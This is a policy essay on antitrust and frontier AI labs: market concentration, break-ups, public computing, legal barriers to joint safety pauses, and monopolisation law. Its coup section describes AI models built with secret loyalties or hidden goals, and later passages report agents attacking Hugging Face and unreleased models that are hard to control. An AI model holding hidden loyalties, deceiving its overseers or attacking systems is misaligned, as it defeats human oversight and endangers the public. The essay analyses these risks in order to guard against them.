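Extra computing power also brings diminishing returns. If a model's error falls with the 0.05 power of the computing power used to train it, a model trained with a tenth of the leader's computing power has only about 12 per cent more error. Prices have fallen quickly too. OpenAI launched its o3 model in 2025 at $10 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), and that August it launched the more capable GPT-5 at $1.25.

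Goldstein and Salib also doubt that user data will entrench the leader, because labs now improve models largely by having them practise on problems with checkable answers. They concede that this could change if, for example, a model had to watch real electricians at work to learn their job.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Goldstein and Salib analyse only the market for models, and accept that the markets for chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated. Sitaraman, in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, written after DeepSeek's success, also describes the model layer as more competitive than the layers beneath it. The economic case for intervening is therefore stronger against the labs' suppliers than against the labs.

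### When profits reward innovation

Goldstein and Salib add that some market power may be useful. They cite work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt suggesting that innovation peaks at an intermediate level of competition. A company with no rivals has little reason to improve, and one whose rivals copy everything immediately cannot recover its costs. Frontier AI may be close to that level, since a few leaders earn extra profits for some months before cheaper models catch up. AEI's *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* goes further and argues that innovation determines the structure of a market, so counting firms gets cause and effect backwards.

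This defence of the industry is uncomfortable for anyone worried about a race, because a lab whose advantage disappears within months has to keep hurrying to earn anything from it. Goldstein and Salib, who both have ties to the Center for AI Safety, take catastrophic risks seriously but treat them as a separate problem that needs its own regulation. They oppose treating labs as utilities, with officials setting prices and quality, because even leading experts disagree about how AI will develop.

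They also describe a future in which labs have a great deal of power but almost none over prices. Four companies each take in $10 trillion a year by automating about 6 per cent of the world economy between them, and fierce competition holds their profit margins to 1 per cent. An antitrust authority would find little to object to, even though much of the world would depend on the four companies' systems.

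### Would a break-up last?

If large labs have lower costs, a break-up may not last. By Goldstein and Salib's figures, if a court turned five labs into six, each would lose about $170 million until one closed or merged. Mergers partly undid the break-up of AT&T, which gave up its local telephone business in 1984. That business became seven regional companies, and by the end of 2006 one of them had bought three of the others and AT&T itself, and had taken the AT&T name. Still, two decades of separation would be a very long time in AI, and regulators could have blocked the mergers.

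A financial crash could concentrate the industry much faster. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (November 2026) warned that a bust like the railways' could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the panic of 1893, railways with about a quarter of America's track went bankrupt, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan combined many of them into larger systems.

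The biggest cloud companies could play a similar role in AI. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that they are rich enough to survive losses and gain in the long run. Labs also owe them huge sums for computers they have promised to rent, so a cloud company might be both a failing lab's main creditor and its most likely buyer. The cloud company might be able to defend such a purchase under American merger policy, which allows some otherwise illegal mergers when a company would fail without one and cannot find a less harmful buyer.

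Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that open-weight models could outlast a crash and support new companies, though it expects the benefits of this boom to spread less widely than those of earlier ones. If a lab went bankrupt, its creditors could sell the weights of its closed models. A regulator should therefore decide before a crash who may buy dangerous models and how a bankrupt lab must protect them.

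The government could rescue a failing lab instead. But Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* urges policymakers to prepare to refuse demands for bailouts from large technology companies. Sharma objects even to the government buying stakes in healthy AI companies, arguing that this would weaken market discipline and further inflate the bubble.

### Publicly owned computing power

A government could add a competitor without breaking up any companies. Narechania and Sitaraman propose a public cloud that would rent out computing power alongside the private ones. If private clouds overcharged, customers could switch to the public one, and researchers whose work has no commercial value could afford to use it. When they wrote, Japan was building a supercomputer for AI companies. The American plan for a National AI Research Resource left unclear whether the government would own the machines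 or rent them. Renting from the largest clouds would give those companies more business.

A public cloud would have to be enormous to support a frontier lab. Nvidia's H100 chip cost about $40,000 when it came out, so 20,000 of them would cost $800 million before buildings and electricity. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was using nearly 90 times the computing power of those 20,000 chips. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a government-backed lab would make much progress at the frontier, since it would have to compete for the same scarce chips and for engineers to whom Meta has reportedly offered $100 million.

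A public cloud with 20,000 chips would support a public lab with a goal that the market neglects, such as safety research. University researchers could use the chips to study many models without asking a lab or its cloud partner for computing time. This would strengthen independent checks on the big labs more than it would increase competition with them. A much larger public cloud might help new labs enter the market.

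### Money and political influence

Zuckerman warns in *AI’s railroad to corruption* that concentrated AI power could bring back the corrupt politics of America's late nineteenth-century Gilded Age. A break-up could help by giving companies different interests. A lab that rents computers and a cloud company that owns them would probably tell Congress different things about a neutrality rule, and lawmakers could learn from the disagreement. But the two companies could still lobby together, through a trade association, on rules they both dislike.

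Breaking up a company does not take money from its shareholders. When the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, John D. Rockefeller received shares in all the successor companies, and he became richer as their value soared. If the worry is that a few founders can buy political influence, taxes and limits on political spending would address it more directly.

### How a small group could seize power

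Even dictators depend on soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials, who can leak a plan or ignore an order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this check on power once it surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy, hacking and weapons design. A small group, or even one person, might then take over an established democracy.

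A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. A lab's chief executive could tell the lab's AI researchers to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which would be harder to notice. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, until an army bought one. Researchers have already built models that hide their real goals, though only as demonstrations.

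A few executives or officials could also keep the most capable models for themselves. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could perform about 10²³ calculations a second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI became as efficient as a brain, the company could therefore run between a million and 10 billion copies of a human-level worker. Someone plotting a coup might need to control only part of an army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

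Davidson and colleagues do not claim to know how many leaders would try to seize power with AI. They think the risk is significantly higher if one project develops frontier AI alone, but still serious if several companies are equally capable. Rival labs make it harder for one group to have exclusive access to the best AI, but they do much less to stop a president who already commands the army. After a break-up, each new company would still have a chief executive who could lock out the staff. If the original model had a secret loyalty, the new companies would all inherit it.

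Most of the safeguards they propose would work however many labs there were.

| Safeguard | What it could prevent | Does it need several companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules against AI systems helping with a coup, tested by independent groups | AI systems obeying one leader's illegal orders | No |
| Audits of models, training data and code | Secret loyalties | No |
| Security that also restricts senior executives | Executives tampering with models or using versions without safeguards | No |
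| Sharing the best capabilities with several independent groups | Exclusive access | No |
| Buying military AI from several suppliers | One supplier's secret loyalty spreading through the armed forces | Yes |
| Limits on how much military AI one person can direct | A president or general using it to take over | No |

Even the rule on military suppliers works only if their models are independent, because three suppliers that build on the same model could all pass on the same secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to a coup. But they expect some to be hard for a leader to remove alone, and think others could prevent the opportunity for a coup from arising.

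### Do rival labs check one another?

Having more labs increases both the number of groups that could attempt a coup and the number that could resist one. Suppose each lab's leaders have a 1 per cent chance of attempting a coup, and an attempt would succeed half the time if nobody else had comparable AI. With a single lab, the risk of a successful coup is 0.5 per cent. With four labs, the total risk is lower only if rival labs cut each attempt's chance of success to less than about one in eight. With thirty labs, that chance would have to fall below one in sixty.

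One in eight seems achievable for four labs of similar strength. If one of them plotted in secret, the other three could help the government defend its networks, offer jobs to whistleblowers and examine a suspicious model with tools as good as the plotter's. With thirty labs, each might be too weak to attempt a plot, but a government would struggle to watch them all. There is no data on any of this, so the choice depends on how much one trusts rivals to notice a secret plan.

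Rivals are a good check only if they are close to the leader, and a break-up can widen the gap. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had 10 per cent more computing power than Google DeepMind, the next largest of the five labs. If a court had split OpenAI in half, DeepMind would have become the leader, with 33 per cent more than Anthropic, the new runner-up. Anyone using a break-up to prevent a takeover would need to consider who would lead afterwards as well as how many companies there would be.

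### Weaker companies and the state

A large company can sometimes refuse the government. If officials offered Anthropic $2 billion to build a system for tracking political opponents, the contract would equal about 2.5 per cent of the company's annual revenue, at the rate it reported in October 2026. The same contract would equal half the annual revenue of a lab with sales of $4 billion, so smaller labs may find it harder to refuse.

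Having more labs also makes it more likely that one will agree to an improper request. But a dominant company's chief executive might also agree to one, or might refuse a lawful request from an elected government. A president could also take control of one dominant lab more easily than of four.

Public ownership of computing power raises a similar problem. If the state owned most of the country's AI chips, officials could cut off a newspaper or an opposition party that relied on them. A public cloud would be safer if it were one of several clouds and an independent body decided who could use it.

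Courts and legislatures that understand the technology are a better check on the state than large companies are. Davidson and colleagues want the legislature as well as the executive to have its own technical experts, and they want rules that stop government AI from serving partisan interests. They would avoid centralizing AI development in a single project unless necessary to reduce other risks.

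A president could also misuse the power to break companies up. White House recordings show that in 1971 Richard Nixon discussed using the threat of antitrust suits to influence the three main television networks. An AI company that feared a similar suit might agree to help with surveillance or propaganda. Requiring a trial and a judge's order before a break-up gives the company some protection. A federal charter of the kind Jayapal proposes would give the company less protection, because politicians could threaten not to renew the charter.

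## When antitrust law stands in the way of safety agreements

In Gan's model of the AI race, holding every lab to the same slow pace lowers the chance of catastrophe far more than removing a competitor does. Labs wouldn't need an agreement if Congress ordered that pace, but if they agreed on it among themselves, they might violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Antitrust law could therefore block the kind of cooperation that people worried about a race want most.

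### Why a joint pause looks like a cartel

Cartels often raise prices by producing less. If oil producers agree to pump a tenth less, the price goes up even if they never agree on a price, so courts treat agreements to limit output much like agreements to fix prices. Two labs that agree to train no new models for six months also limit what they supply. They may not charge more, but their customers pay the same price for an older model.

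Governments have taken legal action before against companies that agreed to hold back a technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing to delay pollution controls, and they settled that year. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. An agreement among AI labs would differ because it would hold back a possible danger instead of a safety measure. But it would still be a promise among rivals not to get ahead of each other, and a court applying the per se rule would not consider their reasons.

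Most other safety cooperation is easier to defend. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that labs could test each other's models, share incident reports and safety research, pool computing power, and set technical standards. None of this has to limit what a lab sells, although labs would need to avoid sharing information about prices or release dates.

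A promise by one company can turn into an agreement between two. OpenAI's charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and the charter says case-by-case agreements would set the details. Felstead thinks such an agreement might illegally limit output. But the charter is so vague about which rivals would qualify that OpenAI may never have to act on it.

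### Alaga and Schuett's scheme

The most developed plan for a joint pause is probably the one proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the other labs, which stop work on similar models. The labs then study the danger, add safeguards, and resume work once the models meet a safety threshold. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit.

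In the loosest version, each lab decides for itself whether to pause, and only public pressure holds it to the plan. This carries little legal risk because the labs have made no agreement, but it also gives each lab little reason to believe its rivals will pause.

In a middle version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, since no lab promises anything to a competitor. But one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work, and courts can find a conspiracy among companies that deal only with a common partner. In a 1939 Supreme Court case, a cinema chain had sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all eight and asking each to insist on minimum ticket prices. The Court upheld the trial judge's inference that the distributors had agreed with each other, although nobody had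 shown that they ever talked. Labs that signed identical contracts with one auditor would know at least as much about each other's intentions as the distributors did.

In the strictest kind of safety agreement, the labs promise each other to pause. A court could treat this promise as a plain limit on output and condemn it under the per se rule.

The scheme's designers cannot easily avoid this problem, because a pause works better when labs commit in writing, notify each other, check that everyone has stopped and punish anyone who cheats. A plaintiff could use each of these measures to prove the agreement and its terms. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two labs can both keep going slowly at moderate levels of danger only if each finds out quickly when the other speeds up. Weekly reports on a rival's training runs would give them that information, but would also be strong evidence in an antitrust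 trial.

### Why a court might reject safety as a defence

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) suggests that labs would find it difficult to defend a pause by saying they had agreed to it to prevent a disaster, even if a judge applied the rule of reason instead of the per se rule. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the rule of reason, a defendant can argue that an agreement helps competition, but not that competition is bad for its industry, because Congress has already decided otherwise.

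AI companies that defended a pause by saying that racing is dangerous would be making an argument much like the engineers'. Felstead suggests that a court might still be more lenient with a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, because the harm from frontier AI could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who were not customers. I would not put much weight on the second reason, because the people who drive over a badly designed bridge did not hire the engineer either, and the Court was not persuaded.

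A narrow pause would probably fare better in court than a general slowdown. The Court accepted that a profession may adopt rules against a specific abuse, such as deceptive bids, and objected to the engineers' rule partly because it banned all competitive bidding. Labs that stopped work on one type of model after a failed test could argue that their agreement was similarly narrow.

Labs may not want to risk a lawsuit over a safety agreement. Suppose 50 million people pay $20 a month for a chatbot, and a jury decides that an agreed slowdown made each subscription worth 5 per cent less. The loss is $600 million a year, which antitrust law triples to $1.8 billion. Each defendant is liable for the whole sum, and one that pays more than its share cannot recover the difference from the others. A lab's lawyers could reasonably advise against a pause even if they expected to win in court.

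### Amodei's proposal and the replies

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, where AI designs its own successors. According to Felstead, the institute wrote that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Anthropic's chief executive went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its next generation. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, and feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He wrote that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk, and that slowing down did not mean halting training.

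His plan had three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the sort of access that employees have. Anthropic promised to do this even if its rivals did not. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination among labs would be "legally challenging". He wrote that the government did not have to join the talks but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", a passage quoted in ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Read literally, this waiver would protect too little, because labs could discuss a limit on the speed of AI development but would still need permission to adopt one.

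Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day, and Altman committed OpenAI to the first step. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed on 15 September that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Altman was right about the evaluators, since each lab can invite them in without consulting anyone, but the labs cannot set a shared speed limit that way.

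### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September in a federal court in northern California. They accuse the companies of violating section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and an injunction, and hope to represent subscribers nationwide.

Price-fixing cases usually depend on secret meetings. These plaintiffs say that the labs' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' posts as the acceptance. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that they also allege private contacts, claiming that company representatives had met regularly in a working group since July. They add that executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement that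 month about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they risked violating antitrust law, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. Asking whether a plan is legal may therefore help someone sue a lab over it. Courts generally protect companies that jointly lobby the government, but a judge can sometimes admit the lobbying as evidence of the companies' intent.

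The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for ongoing improvements as well as for today's model, so if improvements slow and the price stays the same, subscribers have overpaid. Nobody claims that subscription prices rose, and the plaintiffs concede that the alleged agreement is too recent to have affected any product.

That concession is a serious weakness, since a court would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement. The plaintiffs must also show an agreement existed. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that such a complaint needs facts suggesting an agreement, because competitors often do the same thing independently. Musk's post, "Dario is right", is far from a promise to train more slowly. The working group could be more damaging if its members discussed how fast each company would move. If the case survives an early motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs can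 demand the group's records.

The plaintiffs do not say that the labs' safety fears are fake, Stan notes. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if "private self-serving agreements" controlled its safety.

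No court has ruled on whether the labs made any agreement. At the start of October, none of the four companies had answered the complaint, and their answers were due in mid-October. Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins is due to hold the first case conference on 23 December 2026.

All four defendants, or their parent companies, signed the White House accord on 29 September. The president's support would not protect them if they used their meetings under the accord to set a common pace. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to keep its price up. The Court held that the companies would have had no immunity even if federal officials had known about the scheme and quietly approved it, because Congress had not authorised it.

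### From a pact to a law

By November, Amodei was asking mainly for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a managed pace for frontier development. In September he had described the second step of his plan as coordination among companies, but he now described it as governments and industry working together. He still considered a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. In the meantime, Anthropic would start following parts of the framework on its own, which raises no problem under section 1.

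In June, OpenAI wrote that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". Its leaders moved closer to a pact on 30 November, when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) now counts OpenAI among the companies that want to pace AI development.

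OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the piece of text that actually comes next, its perplexity over N pieces is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives two successive pieces of text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 has a perplexity of 4, the same as a model that gives each of four options an equal probability every time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum, and no lab could build a model that scores below it without adequate safeguards.

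Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text. A lab could therefore respect the limit and still compete to build more capable models.

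If labs agreed on a single number as a floor, cheating would be easier to spot than under a vague promise to be careful, but a plaintiff would also have an unusually precise record of what the labs had agreed to hold back. Such an agreement would be much harder to defend under current law than Kaplan's conduct, since Kaplan did not accept OpenAI's terms, or that of a lab that publishes its own scores without agreeing to stop at any particular one.

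### Ways to make a slowdown legal

| Approach | Who has to act | Could it cover a slowdown? | Would it stop private lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | Perhaps, by promising to apply the rule of reason | No |
| Business review letter | Justice Department, when labs ask | Yes, for one specific plan | No |
| Amended research law | Congress | Yes, if Congress removes the current exclusion | No, but it would limit damages |
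| Schiff–Banks bill | Congress | Yes, after written notice | Yes, if labs prove their purpose |
| General exemption | Congress | Yes | Yes |
| Law ordering a slowdown | Congress | Yes, without any agreement | Mostly |

New guidelines would be the easiest to produce. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, calling them out of date. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies have since opened a joint public inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and several respondents have asked for protection for AI safety work, Felstead reported in late June. The agencies had not issued new guidelines by then.

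Restoring the old guidelines would do little for frontier labs. Their general "safety zone" covered only collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 per cent of the market, and it excluded agreements that are illegal per se. The agencies could issue new guidelines explaining when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason, but these would not bind courts or private plaintiffs.

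A business review letter is more specific. Labs describe a plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to sue. This can be quick. In 2020 the agencies promised answers within a week to companies working together to respond to the pandemic. But a letter would not have prevented *Buist*, and labs would have to disclose their plan to the officials who might prosecute them.

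Congress could also amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts judge joint research that qualifies under the Act by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the agencies but still lose in court pay actual damages instead of triple. In the earlier example, they would owe $600 million instead of $1.8 billion. The Act excludes agreements to restrict output, so Felstead suggests adding a time-limited exception, subject to a review, for restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk.

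U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in July 2026. The bill would let companies share information about AI security risks, as an earlier law does for cyberattacks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training, development or release of AI. The risks it lists include theft by hostile states, help with biological or cyber weapons, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself dangerously. Labs could probably use it for much of what Amodei proposed.

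The labs would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before they started, naming the risk and the restriction, but would not have to wait for approval. If someone sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of their conduct had another purpose. That could be difficult, because slowing down also saves money and a plaintiff could quote Amodei's promise that coordination would let labs do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

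The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall danger, for example because a less careful developer would take the lead. The bill's other protections for the public are weaker. It keeps the labs' notices secret and sets no time limit on a slowdown. Its explicit statement that companies may not fix prices or divide up markets applies only to the part on sharing information. American law already lets ocean shipping companies make some agreements about capacity, but the companies must file them with a regulator, which generally has 45 days to examine them before they take effect. A similar waiting period, with an exception for emergencies, would improve the bill.

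A general exemption for AI safety would be simpler for labs but easier to abuse. Felstead opposes one and prefers a narrow mechanism, with conditions to stop labs from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. An American exemption would not protect labs from European authorities, who can accept an agreement that restricts competition only if it meets conditions such as giving consumers a fair share of the benefits.

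If Congress instead ordered developers to stop at defined danger thresholds, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. The order would also bind labs that refused to join a pact. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. Congress would have to choose the thresholds and pay inspectors, though a private pact would also need thresholds and inspectors.

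### The case against an exemption

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and was about to sell shares to the public when its chief executive suggested slowing the race.

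Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on what it limits. Suppose one lab scores 100 on some measure of capability and its closest rival scores 90. If each may improve by at most 10 points a year, the leader stays 10 points ahead while the agreement lasts. If neither may pass 110 until it has shown that its safeguards work, the rival can catch up while the leader waits. Amodei's September essay proposed limits on the rate of progress, so it is more open than OpenAI's proposal to the charge that it protects Anthropic's lead. But a limit on the level of capability could make the race more dangerous once the labs lift it, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, the leader takes more risks when the runner-up is close.

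An exemption would also give large labs more freedom to agree on safety standards that a smaller lab could not afford. Congress might choose the same standards, but the smaller lab could at least lobby against them and challenge them in court.

Labs may not need an antitrust exemption for most of their safety work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues that existing legal routes leave more room than the debate about an exemption suggests. One such route is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. But Congress wrote the Act mainly to increase the supply of things the country needs, so using it to limit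 AI would stretch its purpose.

Until Congress acts, each lab could publish its own limit on how fast it will develop AI and have an outside evaluator report whether the lab stays within that limit. The labs would have to set their limits separately, and the evaluator would have to keep each lab's plans confidential from the others. Each lab could then see that its rivals had slowed down without having made an agreement with them, but a rival could speed up again at any time.

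## Whether antitrust law can check a company with a decisive AI lead

A lab that speeds up while its rivals hold back might eventually gain a decisive lead, an advantage in AI capability so large that rivals and perhaps governments can no longer constrain it. American antitrust law might not check such a company, because it punishes improper ways of gaining or keeping market power, and a lab could get very far ahead without using any of them.

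### How a lab could pull away

A lab would most likely gain a decisive lead by using its own AI to speed up its research, so that each model helps build a better one. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but AI cannot yet design its own successor without people.

The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an evaluation group that had access to Anthropic's internal data. METR found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that this estimate is uncertain, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that the acceleration is clear only if one counts models Anthropic has not released.

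Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why Anthropic's researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.) Capability depends on computing power as well as on algorithms, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

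pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

and labour has to become four to nine times as productive to make discovery two to three times as fast. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, because researchers find the easiest improvements first.

A small head start can then become a large gap. Suppose one lab is three months ahead of another, and each lab's pace doubles when its models reach a certain level. By the time the second lab reaches that level, the first has made further progress that would have taken six months at the old pace. If the pace rises tenfold instead, that progress would have taken two and a half years. The second lab is still only three months behind, but its rival may have far better AI. In the scenario *AI 2027*, rivals are three to nine months behind the leading lab.

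### Why the lead might not last

Goldstein and Salib expect cheap copying by rivals to prevent a lasting monopoly, but their best examples, such as DeepSeek catching up with GPT-4, involve models that anyone could use. Rivals can study a model's answers and train their own models on them only if the lab releases the model.

Ideas can still leak when employees change jobs or talk to friends at other companies. Anthropic clearly worries about this, since it removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A spy who stole a model's weights could wipe out much of the lead at once, though the thief would also need enough chips to run the model.

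Computing power may be the biggest obstacle to a lasting lead. In Cotra's simple formula, if AI makes the leader's researchers ten times as productive and a rival's five times, the rival can keep up by using twice as much computing power for experiments. Google, which held more AI computing power than anyone else at the end of 2025, might manage that by taking chips from its cloud customers, but a smaller lab could not.

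Research may also speed up less than the benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside the labs with benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI can reliably complete. The estimated tasks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI's models manage in its own work, and 41 times as long as those at Google.

Past technology leaders have often lost their position suddenly. In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) notes that the iPhone and Android phones displaced Nokia and BlackBerry. He objects to regulators acting before they can identify any harm to competition. That history is less reassuring for AI, because a lab with the best AI researchers, human or artificial, would probably invent the next breakthrough itself.

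### Which market would the lab monopolise?

If the Justice Department sued the leading lab for monopolisation under section 2 of the Sherman Act, it would first have to define a market. In a 1956 case about cellophane, the U.S. Supreme Court asked which products buyers could reasonably use instead. Du Pont made about three quarters of the cellophane sold in the United States, but it won because the Court included other flexible wrappings, such as waxed paper and foil, in the market. The lab's lawyers would similarly argue that customers can choose among Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and several open-weight models.

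A worse problem for the government is that the lab might not sell its strongest model to anyone. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports for Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The companies could still sell products made with those models in fields such as science and mathematics. The sources worry mainly about safety, since the models have been hard to control in tests. But a lab that withheld a model for safety reasons would also be keeping its main source of power off the market.

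This already happens on a smaller scale. In August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily to write code and generate data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic called it one of many exploratory models it never intended to sell.

The government can draw some support from an old aluminium case, *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (Hand, 1945). Alcoa used much of its metal in its own factories, so its market share depended on what the court counted. Hand considered three figures for that share.

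| What the court could count | Alcoa's share | Judge Hand's view |
|---|---|---|
| Recycled metal, but not metal that Alcoa used itself | 33% | Certainly not a monopoly |
| Recycled metal and metal that Alcoa used itself | 64% | Doubtful |
| Metal that Alcoa used itself, but not recycled metal | over 90% | A monopoly |

Judge Hand included the metal that Alcoa used itself in its market share, because every product Alcoa made from it reduced other manufacturers' demand for aluminium. The same method could greatly change an AI lab's market share. If a lab sells 40 units of AI work and uses another 60 itself, while its rivals sell 60 and use none, it has 40 per cent of sales but does 62.5 per cent of all the work.

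Hand's reasoning fits a lab that uses its secret model to write software or design drugs for sale, because those products take business from other companies. It fits less well if the model only does AI research. That research may not affect any customer until the lab sells something based on it, and by then the lab's lead may be much larger.

### Power without high prices

The government next has to show monopoly power. Economists usually look for high prices, but a lab that wanted customers' data or goodwill might keep its prices low. Low prices alone would not defeat the case. In a 1946 case against the big tobacco companies, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company has monopoly power if it can raise prices or exclude competitors, whether or not it does so.

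The government could argue that the lab can ruin its rivals at any time by releasing its secret model. This would be difficult to prove. Judges normally infer monopoly power from a large market share that newcomers cannot easily take away, and they have little experience of inferring it from an unreleased product. The government would need access to the model, and expert witnesses would disagree about what customers would pay for it.

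The government could instead accuse the lab of attempting to monopolise, which section 2 of the Sherman Act also forbids. It would have to prove that the lab intended to gain a monopoly and had a dangerous probability of doing so. An early case would be easier to bring on this theory, but the government would still have to prove anticompetitive conduct.

### Winning with a better product

That requirement is probably the government's biggest obstacle. In *United States v. Grinnell*, a 1966 case about alarm companies, the Supreme Court distinguished the wilful acquisition or maintenance of monopoly power from growth due to "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". A lead gained by using good AI to build better AI looks very much like growth due to a superior product.

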